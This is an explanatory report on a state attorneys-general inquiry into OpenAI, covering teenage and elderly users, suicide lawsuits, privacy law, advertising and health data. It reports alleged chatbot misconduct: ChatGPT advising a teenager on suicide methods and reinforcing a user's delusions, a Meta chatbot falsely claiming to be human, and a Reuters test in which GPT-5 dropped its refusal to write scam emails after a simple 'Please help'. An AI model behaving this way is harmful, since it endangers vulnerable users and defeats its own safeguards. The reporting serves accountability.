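Independent surveys show more fully what teenagers do, though most cover chatbots in general rather than ChatGPT alone. Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 between 25 September and 9 October 2025. Nearly a third used chatbots every day, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. Scientific American reported that 59% had used ChatGPT, far more than had used any other chatbot.

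Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that just over half of teenagers had used chatbots for help with schoolwork and 12% had received emotional support from them. The United States has about 21 million people of that age, so 12% would be around 2.5 million. Pew's finding doesn't contradict OpenAI's figures, because the same person can use a chatbot for both purposes.

In another survey, conducted for Common Sense Media in April and May 2025, about one in three of 1,060 American teenagers said they had used AI companions for social interaction or relationships. The questions were about products that people treat as digital friends, such as those of Character.AI, so the result is weak evidence about ChatGPT.

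The Digital Wellness Lab (2026) surveyed teenagers in several countries and found that they still used chatbots mainly for learning and research. A growing share, particularly in Brazil, also wanted personal advice or social connection from chatbots, and the pattern depended on how heavily they used them. OpenAI could break down its own data in the same way.

Surveys rely on memory and honesty, and a teenager may not want to admit to confiding in a chatbot. OpenAI's records don't rely on either, but they can't show what the person was doing elsewhere or how they felt afterwards.

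### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. Adam had started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to *Raine v. OpenAI*, a summary of the complaint by the law firm Tyson & Mendes. His parents allege that ChatGPT later advised him on methods of suicide and offered to help him write a note, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

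They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but that the company never ended a conversation or alerted anyone. If this is true, the main problem was that OpenAI had no procedure for acting on the danger its software detected.

In October 2025 the family also alleged that OpenAI had once required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, but in May 2024 instructed it to continue such conversations. OpenAI could argue that an abrupt refusal can make a suicidal person feel abandoned. The states can check the company's files for the reason it made the change. The files should contain clinicians' advice if clinicians recommended it, and may also show whether managers wanted longer conversations.

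In its November 2025 court response, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. The company also said that he had been suicidal before he used ChatGPT, had evaded its safeguards, and had broken its rules by using it without a parent's permission.

The argument about permission is the weakest, because OpenAI did not check for permission at the time and parental controls did not yet exist. A jury may doubt that a 16-year-old should bear the consequences of breaking a rule the company did not enforce. The repeated advice to seek help is better evidence for OpenAI, though it would count for less if the same conversations also contained encouragement.

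The case has not reached trial. In early 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy ordered it coordinated with similar lawsuits so that one judge could manage their common issues. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported 13 cases, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reported 12. Adam's father opposed coordination, which paused the cases until a trial judge took over, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026).

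By December there were 33 coordinated cases before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No trial date for the Raines has been reported. The two sides disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would protect the company from product liability law. Under that law, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. The dispute matters less to the states because consumer protection laws generally cover both products and services.

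The states may learn more about OpenAI's current protections from one of the newer cases. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, after OpenAI had introduced parental controls and begun rolling out age prediction. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father says ChatGPT convinced Mathias that someone of his character was bound to suffer. The family alleges that in March he told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services.

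According to Focal News, Mathias began using ChatGPT in 2023, when he was at most 13. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's software had identified him as a minor. If it had, his case would show how well the protections themselves worked; otherwise, it would show that age prediction had failed or was not yet operating on his account.

### Children's privacy and chatbot laws

The main federal law is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). It applies to online services aimed at children under 13, and to other services whose operators actually know they are collecting personal information from a child under 13. Operators must explain what they collect, get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting it, and let parents review and delete it. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the law, and state attorneys general can also sue under it in federal court.

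OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT is a general-audience service and that children under 13 are banned from using it. Under COPPA, the states would then need to show that OpenAI knew about particular children. A parent's email about a 10-year-old's account would be good evidence. An internal estimate that 2% of users are under 13 would be weaker because it identifies no particular child, but it could support a deception claim if OpenAI had told parents that young children couldn't access ChatGPT.

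Families cannot sue under COPPA itself. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that a mother and her two children nevertheless filed a proposed class action in October 2026 over OpenAI's acquisition of children's data. The eight states that sued that week also accuse the company of collecting such data without proper consent.

COPPA covers only children under 13, but New York's Child Data Protection Act covers everyone under 18. Since June 2025, it has generally required companies to get informed consent before using a teenager's data for anything not strictly necessary to the service. Research and development do not count as necessary. New York could therefore ask why OpenAI uses teenagers' chats to improve its models by default, and whether it treats New Yorkers differently. As with COPPA, whether the act applies depends mostly on what the company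 knows about a user's age.

California and New York also have laws written specifically for chatbots:

- California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026 and covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. Companies must have a protocol for conversations about suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human, and take steps to prevent sexual content. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.
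- New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and protects users of every age. Companies must try to detect suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and regularly remind them that they are not talking to a human. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.

Several other states passed chatbot laws in 2026, with varying terms. OpenAI may dispute that these laws cover ChatGPT, which it sells as a general assistant. New York's law, for instance, covers only systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a dialogue on personal matters. ChatGPT can do all three, but a court might ask whether it does so routinely.

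Some laws depend on whether a company knows that a user is a minor. Once OpenAI's software has labelled someone a probable minor, the company will find it harder to claim that it didn't know. Courts have not settled whether an estimate counts as knowledge. If it does, a company could reduce its legal duties by not estimating ages, so the states have good reason not to punish OpenAI merely for trying to estimate them.

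### Records that would test OpenAI's claims

The states can compare each public claim with the records behind it:

| OpenAI's claim | Records to request |
|---|---|
| It automatically protects users it estimates are under 18 | Error rates for users of known age, broken down by age; memos on how cautious to make the software; cases of minors moved to the adult version |
| It may alert parents to serious dangers | The times of each flag, review and alert; a sample of risky conversations that led to no alert |
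| Safeguards reduce teenagers' exposure to harmful content | All tests for users under 18, including long conversations and unpublished results; failures that staff knew about at launch |
| Users must be at least 13 | Internal estimates of younger users; complaints from parents; records of closed accounts and deleted data |
| Teenagers average under 15 minutes a day | Time spent by the heaviest 1% and 5%, including at night; the method for identifying teenagers |
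| Nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning or similar purposes | The definition of each category; the share who also seek emotional support |

The dates on these records matter as much as their contents, because in June 2026 OpenAI cited age prediction to the press as one of its protections for minors. If its latest tests at that time still showed that the software missed about one in eight minors, parents could reasonably have wanted to know. OpenAI would reply that it has openly called the system imperfect, and a court would have to decide whether that warning was enough.

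## Why the subpoena asks about older people

No public document explains why the states asked OpenAI about older people. The *Wall Street Journal* list that Goddard reprinted refers to older people only in the phrase "activities related to minors and seniors", and the attorneys general have not elaborated. Any explanation is therefore an inference from the states' laws and from harms already public by June 2026.

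The closest thing to an official reason is a sentence in the December 2025 letter to AI companies, where the Attorneys General named "the elderly", children and people with mental illness as vulnerable groups that sycophantic and delusional outputs had harmed. They also cited the deaths of two older people. None of their 16 demands was specifically about older people, though several were about children.

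### Extra penalties

Several states let a court increase a company's penalty if its misconduct harmed older people. In New York, section 349-c of the General Business Law, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-C*, lets a court add up to $10,000 if the illegal conduct was "perpetrated against one or more elderly persons", meaning people aged 65 or older. This penalty applies on top of section 349 and Executive Law 63(12), the two statutes New York is most likely to use against OpenAI.

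The court must consider whether the company knew it was directing its conduct at older people, or wilfully disregarded their rights. It must also consider the harm, including the loss of a home, a pension or retirement savings, and physical, emotional or economic damage to someone whose age, poor health or impaired understanding made them substantially more vulnerable. The attorney general can spend the money only on investigating and prosecuting consumer fraud against older people.

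California's version, section 17206.1 of the Business and Professions Code, allows an extra penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation against a person who is 65 or older or disabled, according to the text on FindLaw. The factors are similar to New York's, but they include whether the company "should have known" whom its conduct was directed at, which is easier to prove than New York's wilful disregard. California also counts a mental illness as a disability if it substantially limits a major life activity, such as working. California could therefore seek the extra penalty for a violation against a 30-year-old with psychosis, while New York could not.

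Suppose a court finds that OpenAI misled 100 users, 20 of them over 65, and counts each user as a separate violation. The ordinary maximum penalty per violation is $2,500 in California, according to the California Attorney General, and $5,000 in New York, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 350-D*.

| Maximum penalty | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary penalty for 100 users | $250,000 | $500,000 |
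| Extra penalty for the 20 older users | $50,000 | $10,000 or $200,000 |
| Total | $300,000 | $510,000 or $700,000 |

New York has two possible totals because section 349-c allows "an additional civil penalty" but omits the words "for each violation", which California's law includes. A court could read section 349-c as allowing one penalty for the whole case or one for each older victim.

Other states are stricter. Colorado, reportedly a leader of the inquiry, allows a penalty of up to $50,000 for a violation against someone aged 60 or older, and up to $20,000 for other violations.

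To obtain these penalties, the states would need to know how many older people the conduct affected and what OpenAI knew about them, and much of that evidence would be in OpenAI's records. A careful lawyer would ask for it even without a particular victim in mind, so the penalties alone could explain why the subpoena mentions older people.

The states that have sued OpenAI have concentrated on children. The Florida Attorney General asked for civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, although Florida law allows $15,000 when the victim is 60 or older. Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight lawsuits filed in October emphasise OpenAI's claims to parents and the risks to children. The states may have had less evidence about older people, or thought a case about children would be more persuasive.

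### What older people use chatbots for

In February 2026, 19% of Americans aged 65 or older said they used ChatGPT, up from 10% in 2025 and 4% in 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026). Pew changed the wording of its question in 2026, which may explain some of the latest increase. The country has just over 60 million people of that age, so 19% would be around 12 million. Among adults under 30, 61% said they used ChatGPT.

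Older people don't seem especially likely to confide in chatbots. One in five adults under 30 said they got emotional support from a chatbot, a higher share than among older adults, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Pew also found that 20% of people aged 65 or older used chatbots to search for information. That is nearly the same as the share who used ChatGPT at all, so most older users probably use chatbots to look things up.

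Bad health advice is therefore a more plausible concern than emotional dependence for most of this group. In an online survey by AARP, an advocacy group for Americans over 50, 41% of AI users over 50 said they had asked an AI tool a health question. Many of them were probably well under 65, and asking a question doesn't show that they were harmed. But a wrong answer about medicines can be more dangerous to someone who takes several. AARP's *Navigating the World of AI* also found that people over 50, especially those over 70, need to understand AI better.

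The letter from the attorneys general cites one medical report of such harm. A 60-year-old man replaced his table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT, and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. He was the user, so the case bears directly on how ChatGPT treats older people. But his doctors never saw the conversation and couldn't tell exactly what ChatGPT had told him. He was also too young to be covered by New York's or California's age-based penalty, which applies to harm against people 65 and older.

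### Scams written with chatbots

Older people can also be harmed by a chatbot they have never used, because criminals can use chatbots to write scam messages. Americans aged 60 or older reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024.

In 2025, the news agency Reuters and Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher, tested whether such messages could fool older people. Reporters had chatbots write several dozen scam emails and chose the nine that seemed most convincing, according to the Reuters report reprinted by Carrier Management (2025). The researchers recruited 108 volunteers through a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California, and sent each of them between one and three emails. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked on a link, according to Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*

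The test included no younger people, so it does not show that older people are easier to fool. The 12 clicks came from 268 emails, a success rate of 4.5%. According to the cybersecurity firm Proofpoint, cited by Reuters, 5.8% of the simulated scam emails that companies sent to their own employees succeeded. The two figures are hard to compare because the emails differed and the older volunteers knew they were in a study about email, which may have made them more cautious. A click led only to a page explaining the study, so nobody knows how many of the 12 would have sent money.

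None of the 33 emails written by ChatGPT drew a click. This is weak evidence about ChatGPT's safety, because 33 emails as persuasive as the study's average would still have had about a 22% chance of getting no clicks. Reuters also warned that the study was not designed to compare chatbots.

GPT-5 at first refused a Reuters reporter's request to write deceptive emails asking older people to donate to a fake charity. When the reporter added "Please help", it wrote three fundraising emails for a "fictional" organisation, with places to insert links. Three people who had been forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia also told Reuters that they had routinely used ChatGPT there. OpenAI replied that it worked to identify and disrupt such misuse and cut off those responsible.

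Fraud would still be a difficult basis for a case against OpenAI, because the criminal, not the company, deceives the victim. The states would have a better case if OpenAI had advertised its protections against fraud while its own tests showed that they often failed. They could search OpenAI's files for such tests and for any estimate of how many scammers target older people.

### The deaths of two older people

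The 76-year-old man in the attorneys general's letter was Thongbue Wongbandue, a retiree from New Jersey who had been cognitively impaired since a stroke. In March 2025, a Meta chatbot with the persona of a young woman told him it was real and invited him to meet in New York. The letter quotes one of its messages: "I'm REAL, and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU". He fell on his way to the train and died a few days later.

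Wongbandue was the user, and his death shows how a chatbot's false claim to be human can endanger someone with impaired judgment. His death is weak evidence about OpenAI because Meta made the chatbot and gave it a flirtatious persona, but it gives the states a reason to ask whether ChatGPT has made similar claims to confused users. His impairment probably mattered more than his age, and most 76-year-olds would not have believed the chatbot.

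The other death involved ChatGPT. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft that December. According to Fortune (2025), the estate alleged that ChatGPT had intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother.

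Soelberg's own estate sued OpenAI separately in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT told him that he was not crazy, that he had computer chips in his brain, and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the case because the Adams case overlapped with it. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He reasoned that OpenAI might have known of a risk that a deluded user would harm himself without knowing of a risk to other people, or the reverse. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true.

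Adams was the victim of someone else's use of ChatGPT. A warning on her son's screen would not have reached her, and she had no account settings to change. The text of section 349-c does not require an older victim to be a customer, but New York would first have to prove a breach of one of its consumer protection laws. OpenAI would argue that those laws protect people who buy or use a product.

Her age also explains little about what happened, since the delusions were her son's. The case gives the states a much stronger reason to investigate sycophancy than how ChatGPT treats older users. They may still want to know whether OpenAI considered the danger to delusional users' relatives, who are often their caregivers.

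### Whether older adults need their own protections

OpenAI has announced several protections for minors but no comparable set for older adults. Its June statement mentioned adults only as "people experiencing difficult situations", whom ChatGPT directs to "trusted human contacts" and other help. It is unclear from the passages quoted by Condon and ConsumerAffairs whether ChatGPT only encourages users to call these contacts or OpenAI sometimes contacts them itself.

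Age prediction does not help here because it is designed to separate minors from adults, so a 25-year-old and an 85-year-old both get the adult version of ChatGPT. But OpenAI may not need new software to study its older users, because it already has a date of birth for many accounts, and a 70-year-old has less reason than a 15-year-old to lie about it. The states could ask whether OpenAI has ever compared complaints or harmful answers by age group. If it hasn't, it can more easily say that it did not know of a problem, but it will have trouble claiming that its safeguards work for older people.

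Safeguards for people in distress would miss some of the most dangerous situations for older people. Someone who calmly asks whether to move a pension into a fraudulent investment shows no sign of a crisis, and neither does someone looking forward to meeting a new friend.

Many older adults would find protections like those for teenagers patronising, even though such protections are the obvious remedy. AARP's *AI and Independence* (2026) found that 53% of adults were extremely or very concerned about keeping their independence as they aged. One participant said, "You might have a support system, but you are the driver," and counted making his own financial and health decisions as part of independence.

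This is a strong objection to automatic restrictions based on age. In the Reuters test, 96 of the 108 volunteers clicked on nothing, so a rule based on age alone would restrict many people who were managing well. Adult children normally have no legal authority over a competent parent, whereas parents do have it over a 15-year-old. An alert to the family could also reach the abuser, because relatives commit much of the financial abuse of older people.

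The objection does not apply to the extra penalties, which put no limits on what an older person can do. It is also much weaker against protections that adults choose for themselves. For example, a user could name a friend for OpenAI to contact if conversations became alarming, and could change or remove that person at any time. But people who are already confused or deluded are unlikely to set this up, so OpenAI would have to offer it before they needed it. OpenAI could also warn users of every age about requests for money or sudden changes to medication, which would protect older people without OpenAI having to decide who is old.

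## How to trace user data, health data and advertising in ChatGPT

Suppose an adult on ChatGPT's free plan writes that their knee has hurt since they took up running, and asks which shoes to buy. OpenAI stores the message, may train future models on it and can use it to choose an advertisement. Each step should leave internal records that the states can compare with what OpenAI tells the public.

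### What OpenAI keeps, and for how long

OpenAI collects each message and any file, image or recording sent with it, according to its *US privacy policy* (2026), last updated on 10 September. It also logs the time, device and IP address, and uses the address to estimate the user's general location. The account holds a name, contact details and a date of birth, so OpenAI can usually connect a message about a sore knee to a particular person.

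The chat stays in the account until the user deletes it. It then disappears from view immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. The company can keep it longer for security or legal reasons, and its privacy policy gives "a lawful subpoena" as an example.

Another exception is that deleting a chat does not remove any copy that OpenAI has already "de-identified" and separated from the account to improve its models. The states should ask how soon after a conversation OpenAI makes these copies, because if it usually does so within a day or two, most people who delete a chat will be too late.

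Some data also outlasts the chat or the connection it came from. If the runner uploaded a scan of the knee, ChatGPT may have saved the file separately, in which case deleting the chat would not delete the file. OpenAI explains on another help page that data from a connected app stays in any chat that used it, even after the user disconnects the app. A temporary chat doesn't appear in the user's history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

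Training and memory are separate uses of the same message. For memory, ChatGPT saves details about a user and draws on them in that user's later chats. According to OpenAI, the controls are in different menus, so ChatGPT may still mention a user's knee problem six months later even if they opted out of training. Even a temporary chat can draw on existing memories unless the user turns personalisation off at the start.

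OpenAI may train its models on consumers' chats unless they opt out. Opting out can't easily undo past training, because a model doesn't store each message in a place where an engineer could find and delete it.

### Who can see the message

OpenAI's staff and contractors may read the message, because the company monitors chats for misuse and uses outside firms for support and safety work. On a business account, the employer's administrators can read it too. OpenAI can also give it to the authorities when the law requires it, or when the company decides in its "sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms.

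Users can't learn from the policy how often a human reads their chats. OpenAI's access logs should show who opened a conversation, when and why. A user would have little to worry about if reviewers open one chat in a million, but if they routinely read conversations about illness, many people would probably want to know before typing.

### How ChatGPT chooses advertisements

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, according to its *Ads in ChatGPT*. Ads can appear for people on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan, but not on more expensive plans or in temporary chats. By 11 August, OpenAI had also launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

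An advertisement normally appears in a labelled box below ChatGPT's answer. The box shows the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description and a picture. Free users can avoid advertisements without paying if they accept a lower message limit and lose some tools, such as image generation.

OpenAI's system chooses an advertisement for the runner based on the conversation's topic and what the runner seems to want. It compares these with each advertisement's text, the page it links to and its "context hints", which are the advertiser's descriptions of conversations that suit the product (OpenAI's guide for advertisers). If several advertisements qualify, the system ranks them partly by relevance and partly by how much each advertiser has bid.

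When personalised advertising is on, the system can also use past chats, memories and the advertisements a person has clicked or hidden. If the person turns it off, the system relies on the current chat and a few basic facts. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* lists general location and device type among these facts. The runner would probably still see advertisements for shoes, but an earlier conversation about a marathon in Boston should no longer lead to advertisements for hotels there.

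Advertisers receive total views and clicks, and OpenAI says they never get chats, memories, names or email addresses. But even if OpenAI keeps its promise not to share conversations, an advertiser could still learn something from a click. If a shop runs an advertisement only in conversations about sore knees and links it to a page used for no other advertisement, the shop can guess that visitors to that page were discussing sore knees. If a visitor then buys something and gives a name, the shop can connect that guess to a named customer.

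Advertisers also send data to OpenAI. i-SCOOP, a business technology site, describes a tracking pixel, which is hidden code on an advertiser's website that reports purchases and sign-ups to OpenAI. OpenAI can then tell, for example, whether a runner who saw an ad for shoes bought them. Only selected advertisers had the pixel when i-SCOOP described it.

In March 2026, OpenAI said its US test was bringing in more than $100 million a year, a figure projected from early sales. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reported an internal target of $2.4 billion for 2026. No later figure for actual revenue has come to light, so it is unclear whether the company is near that target. As with the 2025 goal for daily users, investigators could ask what managers proposed doing to reach the target.

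### Which users and subjects OpenAI excludes

OpenAI does not show advertisements to accounts that it identifies as belonging to someone under 18, using either the stated age or its age prediction software. Minors whom the software misclassifies as adults could still see them. A 14-year-old who uses ChatGPT without logging in could also see them, because there is no account to identify. OpenAI says that advertisements for logged-out users are suitable for all ages, but this protects minors less than showing them no advertisements, and parents may not notice the difference.

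OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, bar advertisements from many conversations, including those about self-harm, politics, weapons, gambling or sexual content, and those where a user reveals grief, loneliness, serious money trouble or an unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. They also bar advertisements from conversations about "a sensitive health condition" affecting the user, a relative or a close friend.

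OpenAI's general page for users states that advertisements are not eligible to appear near "personal health", which would seem to cover a conversation about a sore knee. The detailed policy applies to sensitive conditions, and it is hard to say whether a sore knee is one. It also states that a passing reference does not necessarily exclude a conversation from advertising. A user who read only the general page might expect more protection than the policy gives.

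The rules also barely cover later conversations. OpenAI may keep advertisements out of a chat about depression, but with personalisation on, past chats can influence the advertisements in other conversations. OpenAI doesn't clearly say on its page for users that the system ignores past health chats when choosing those advertisements. It does say that it doesn't process sensitive data to infer characteristics about people, which might rule out using those chats, depending on what the company counts as sensitive and as an inference.

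To enforce these exclusions, OpenAI needs software that recognises lonely, grieving or dependent users. That software could produce some of the best evidence in the inquiry. If the software has labelled millions of conversations as showing emotional dependence, OpenAI would struggle to claim that it couldn't measure the problem. Investigators could also use the labels to check whether ChatGPT flattered those users more than others.

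### What changed during 2026

In its June 2025 privacy policy, OpenAI said it did not "share" personal data for advertising based on people's behaviour across websites, according to Infinity Compliance's *OpenAI’s Privacy Policy and Ads Principles seem at odds*. OpenAI dropped that assurance within a year.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 9 February | OpenAI starts testing advertisements, but not for logged-out users or after image generation |
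| 30 April | A new privacy policy lets OpenAI share limited data with marketing partners, so that it can advertise its own products on other sites |
| 10 September | The policy changes from "may receive" to "receive" for data from advertisers, and allows OpenAI to use it to improve its services generally, not only advertisements |
| By October | Logged-out users can see advertisements, and OpenAI is testing them during image generation |

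TechInformed reported the February limits. The April change concerned how OpenAI promotes ChatGPT elsewhere, not the advertisements inside it. The Keyword reported that the shared data consisted of cookie and device identifiers, which let a marketing firm recognise the same browser or phone on another site. Sharing was on by default for free users, who could opt out. OpenAI's policy now describes this as "targeted advertising" and excludes users the company knows are under 18.

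OpenAI still says that it doesn't "sell" personal data. That can be true even if it shares data for targeted advertising, because privacy laws such as California's distinguish between the two. An ordinary user could easily take "we don't sell your data" to mean that no marketing company gets any of it. Whether the statement is deceptive would depend partly on how prominently OpenAI explained the sharing.

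The sentence about sensitive data briefly disappeared from the policy during the spring revision. WIRED's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users* reports that OpenAI called this an error and restored a similar sentence after a reporter asked about it. An error is plausible. Drafts of the policy would show whether anyone proposed removing the sentence.

ConductAtlas, a site that automatically tracks companies' terms, had captured 20 versions of the policy by September. It logged one revision on 12 June, the day New York served the subpoena, but the timing was probably a coincidence. Some versions differ only slightly, and the site's summaries are machine-written, so investigators should compare the policy texts directly.

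The dates matter because a company can change its policy for future data, but can get into trouble if it applies the new terms to data it already has. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, acted against Gateway Learning, which sold *Hooked on Phonics*. The company had rented out customers' details after promising not to, and had then rewritten its policy. The states could ask whether OpenAI shared identifiers it had collected before 30 April.

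### Whether people notice advertising in a chatbot's answers

People often fail to notice when a chatbot promotes something. In 2024, Tang, Sun and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this with 179 people, using a chatbot whose answers contained no advertising, labelled advertising or unlabelled advertising. Participants had trouble spotting the advertising and rated answers with unlabelled advertising more highly. When the researchers told them about the advertising, they found it manipulative and intrusive.

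In 2026, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured how a chatbot's persuasion affects people's choice of sponsored products, in two experiments with 2,012 participants. Each person picked an e-book from a large catalogue, and the researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. With an ordinary search engine that gave those books better positions, 22.4% of people chose one, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. With a chatbot that tried to persuade them, 61.2% did. A "sponsored" label made no significant difference, and when the researchers told the chatbot to hide its aim, fewer than 10% of people detected it.

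These experiments do not show that ChatGPT's advertisements mislead anyone. In both, the chatbot itself did the promoting, whereas OpenAI places advertisements below the answer and says they do not influence it. There appears to be no published test of how well people recognise ChatGPT's own advertising boxes. But the results show why it matters that OpenAI keeps advertisements separate from answers. If payments began to affect answers, few users would notice, and a label might not protect them.

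The states could test for themselves whether advertising changes ChatGPT's recommendations. They could ask it which running shoes to buy, 1,000 times from accounts with advertisements and 1,000 times from accounts without them. If it recommended a particular brand in 20% of the answers without advertisements, samples of that size would usually reveal a rise to about 25% in the answers with them. The accounts would need to be new and otherwise identical, since memory could also change the answers. Investigators would then check whether the brand had bought advertising, and repeat the test with other brands.

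OpenAI could also influence shopping conversations in a subtler way that would be harder to detect, by training a model to prolong them. This would create more places for advertisements without favouring any advertiser. The company says, "We don't optimize for time spent." The measures it uses to judge its advertising team would show whether this is true of advertising, whatever goals the ChatGPT team has for daily use.

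### Health questions and ChatGPT's health feature

In January 2026, OpenAI said that more than 230 million people asked ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. That was about a quarter of its users at the time. The figure includes people asking about anything from healthy recipes to chest pain, so it doesn't measure how many disclosed an illness. If even a small share did, OpenAI would have a very large collection of private medical information.

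OpenAI launched a separate health area in ChatGPT that month. Users could connect medical records and apps such as Apple Health, and ask ChatGPT to explain a test result or prepare questions for a doctor. OpenAI promised to store these conversations separately, with additional encryption, and not to train its main models on them. It also said ordinary chats would have no access to health files or memories.

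These promises covered only the health area. The ordinary rules on training, memory and advertising would apply to the runner who asked about shoes in an ordinary chat, even though the message was partly about a medical problem. OpenAI said that ChatGPT would suggest moving such conversations to the health area, so the states could ask how often it made the suggestion and how many people accepted. Low figures would mean that most health data was outside the feature OpenAI built to protect it.

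### Why the medical privacy law usually doesn't apply

The main federal health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), applies only to certain holders of health information. It covers most doctors and hospitals, health insurers, firms that process medical bills, and contractors that handle patients' data for any of them. It normally does not cover a company that offers a chatbot directly to consumers, although many Americans assume that federal law protects anything they say about their health.

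A hospital must follow HIPAA for the test results in its files, but if a patient downloads a result and gives it to ChatGPT, HIPAA doesn't normally cover OpenAI's copy. HIPAA would apply if the hospital bought a version of ChatGPT and used it on patients' records, because OpenAI would then be the hospital's contractor.

Other laws partly fill the gap. The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule applies to companies outside HIPAA that offer personal health records. These are electronic records that people manage for themselves and that can draw health information from several sources. ChatGPT's health area seems to fit, since it can combine hospital records with data from a fitness app. It is less clear that the rule covers an ordinary chat about a knee.

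Under the rule, a breach includes disclosing health data without the person's permission, as well as theft by hackers. The company must notify the FTC and tell those affected within 60 days. In 2023 the FTC used the rule against GoodRx, a discount prescription service that had sent users' health information to advertising companies such as Facebook. GoodRx paid $1.5 million. The states can't sue under the rule itself, though New York might argue that a violation counts as illegality under Executive Law 63(12).

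Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, is much stricter. It covers information that identifies a person's past, present or future physical or mental health, including anything a company infers. A company needs consent to collect or use this data for anything beyond providing the service the person asked for. It also needs separate consent to share the data and a signed authorisation to sell it. The attorney general and individual consumers can sue over violations.

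Under that act, OpenAI could use the runner's message to answer the question without asking for further consent, but it may need that consent to train a new model on the message. Consent must be a clear, deliberate choice, and accepting general terms of use is not enough. OpenAI's default setting allows training unless the user objects, which does not seem to meet this standard. The company could reply that improving ChatGPT is part of providing it, or that it removes health data before training. Courts have decided very little about the act so far.

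New York has no equivalent. Governor Hochul vetoed a health privacy bill in December 2025, and OpenAI's *U.S. State Privacy Laws* (2026) doesn't list New York among the 19 states whose general privacy laws require special disclosures. Colorado and California are on that list. The coalition's members therefore have quite different privacy laws, and the one law nearly all of them share is the ban on deceiving consumers.

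That ban can be enough to support a case without a medical privacy law. In 2023, for example, the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million to settle FTC charges that it had promised to keep clients' information private and then shared it with Facebook and others for advertising. A similar case against OpenAI would need a specific promise and a record that contradicts it.

### How to check each promise

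| OpenAI's promise | Record or test that would check it |
|---|---|
| It removes deleted chats within 30 days, with exceptions | Put unusual phrases in test chats, delete them, and have engineers search OpenAI's systems after 31 days; count the chats kept under each exception |
| Users can opt out of training | Search training data for messages from test accounts that had opted out |
| Advertisers don't get chats or personal details | Record what a browser sends when someone clicks an advertisement; read the contracts with advertisers |
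| Advertisements don't influence answers | Compare recommendations with and without advertisements; examine what data passes between the two systems |
| No advertisements near personal or mental health | Have clinicians review a random sample of conversations that carried advertisements |
| No advertisements on accounts it identifies as under 18 | Search advertising logs for linked teenage accounts and for minors the software first took for adults |
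| It doesn't infer characteristics from sensitive data | List the interests that its system has assigned to users and look for illnesses, pregnancy or religion |
| It doesn't train its main models on chats in the health area | Trace where each set of training data came from |

Tests with new accounts show only how ChatGPT works now. To learn how it worked earlier, the states would need OpenAI's logs and old versions of its software. They would have a much stronger case if a manager had deliberately loosened an advertising filter to sell more advertisements than if the filter had let one advertisement in 10,000 appear beside a conversation about cancer by mistake.

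### How Character.AI's chats became an asset

Private conversations can also be sold along with the company that holds them. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell or license substantially all its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). These assets included the chats of more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, *Fortune*, 2026) reports that the buyer would also get internet addresses and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged.

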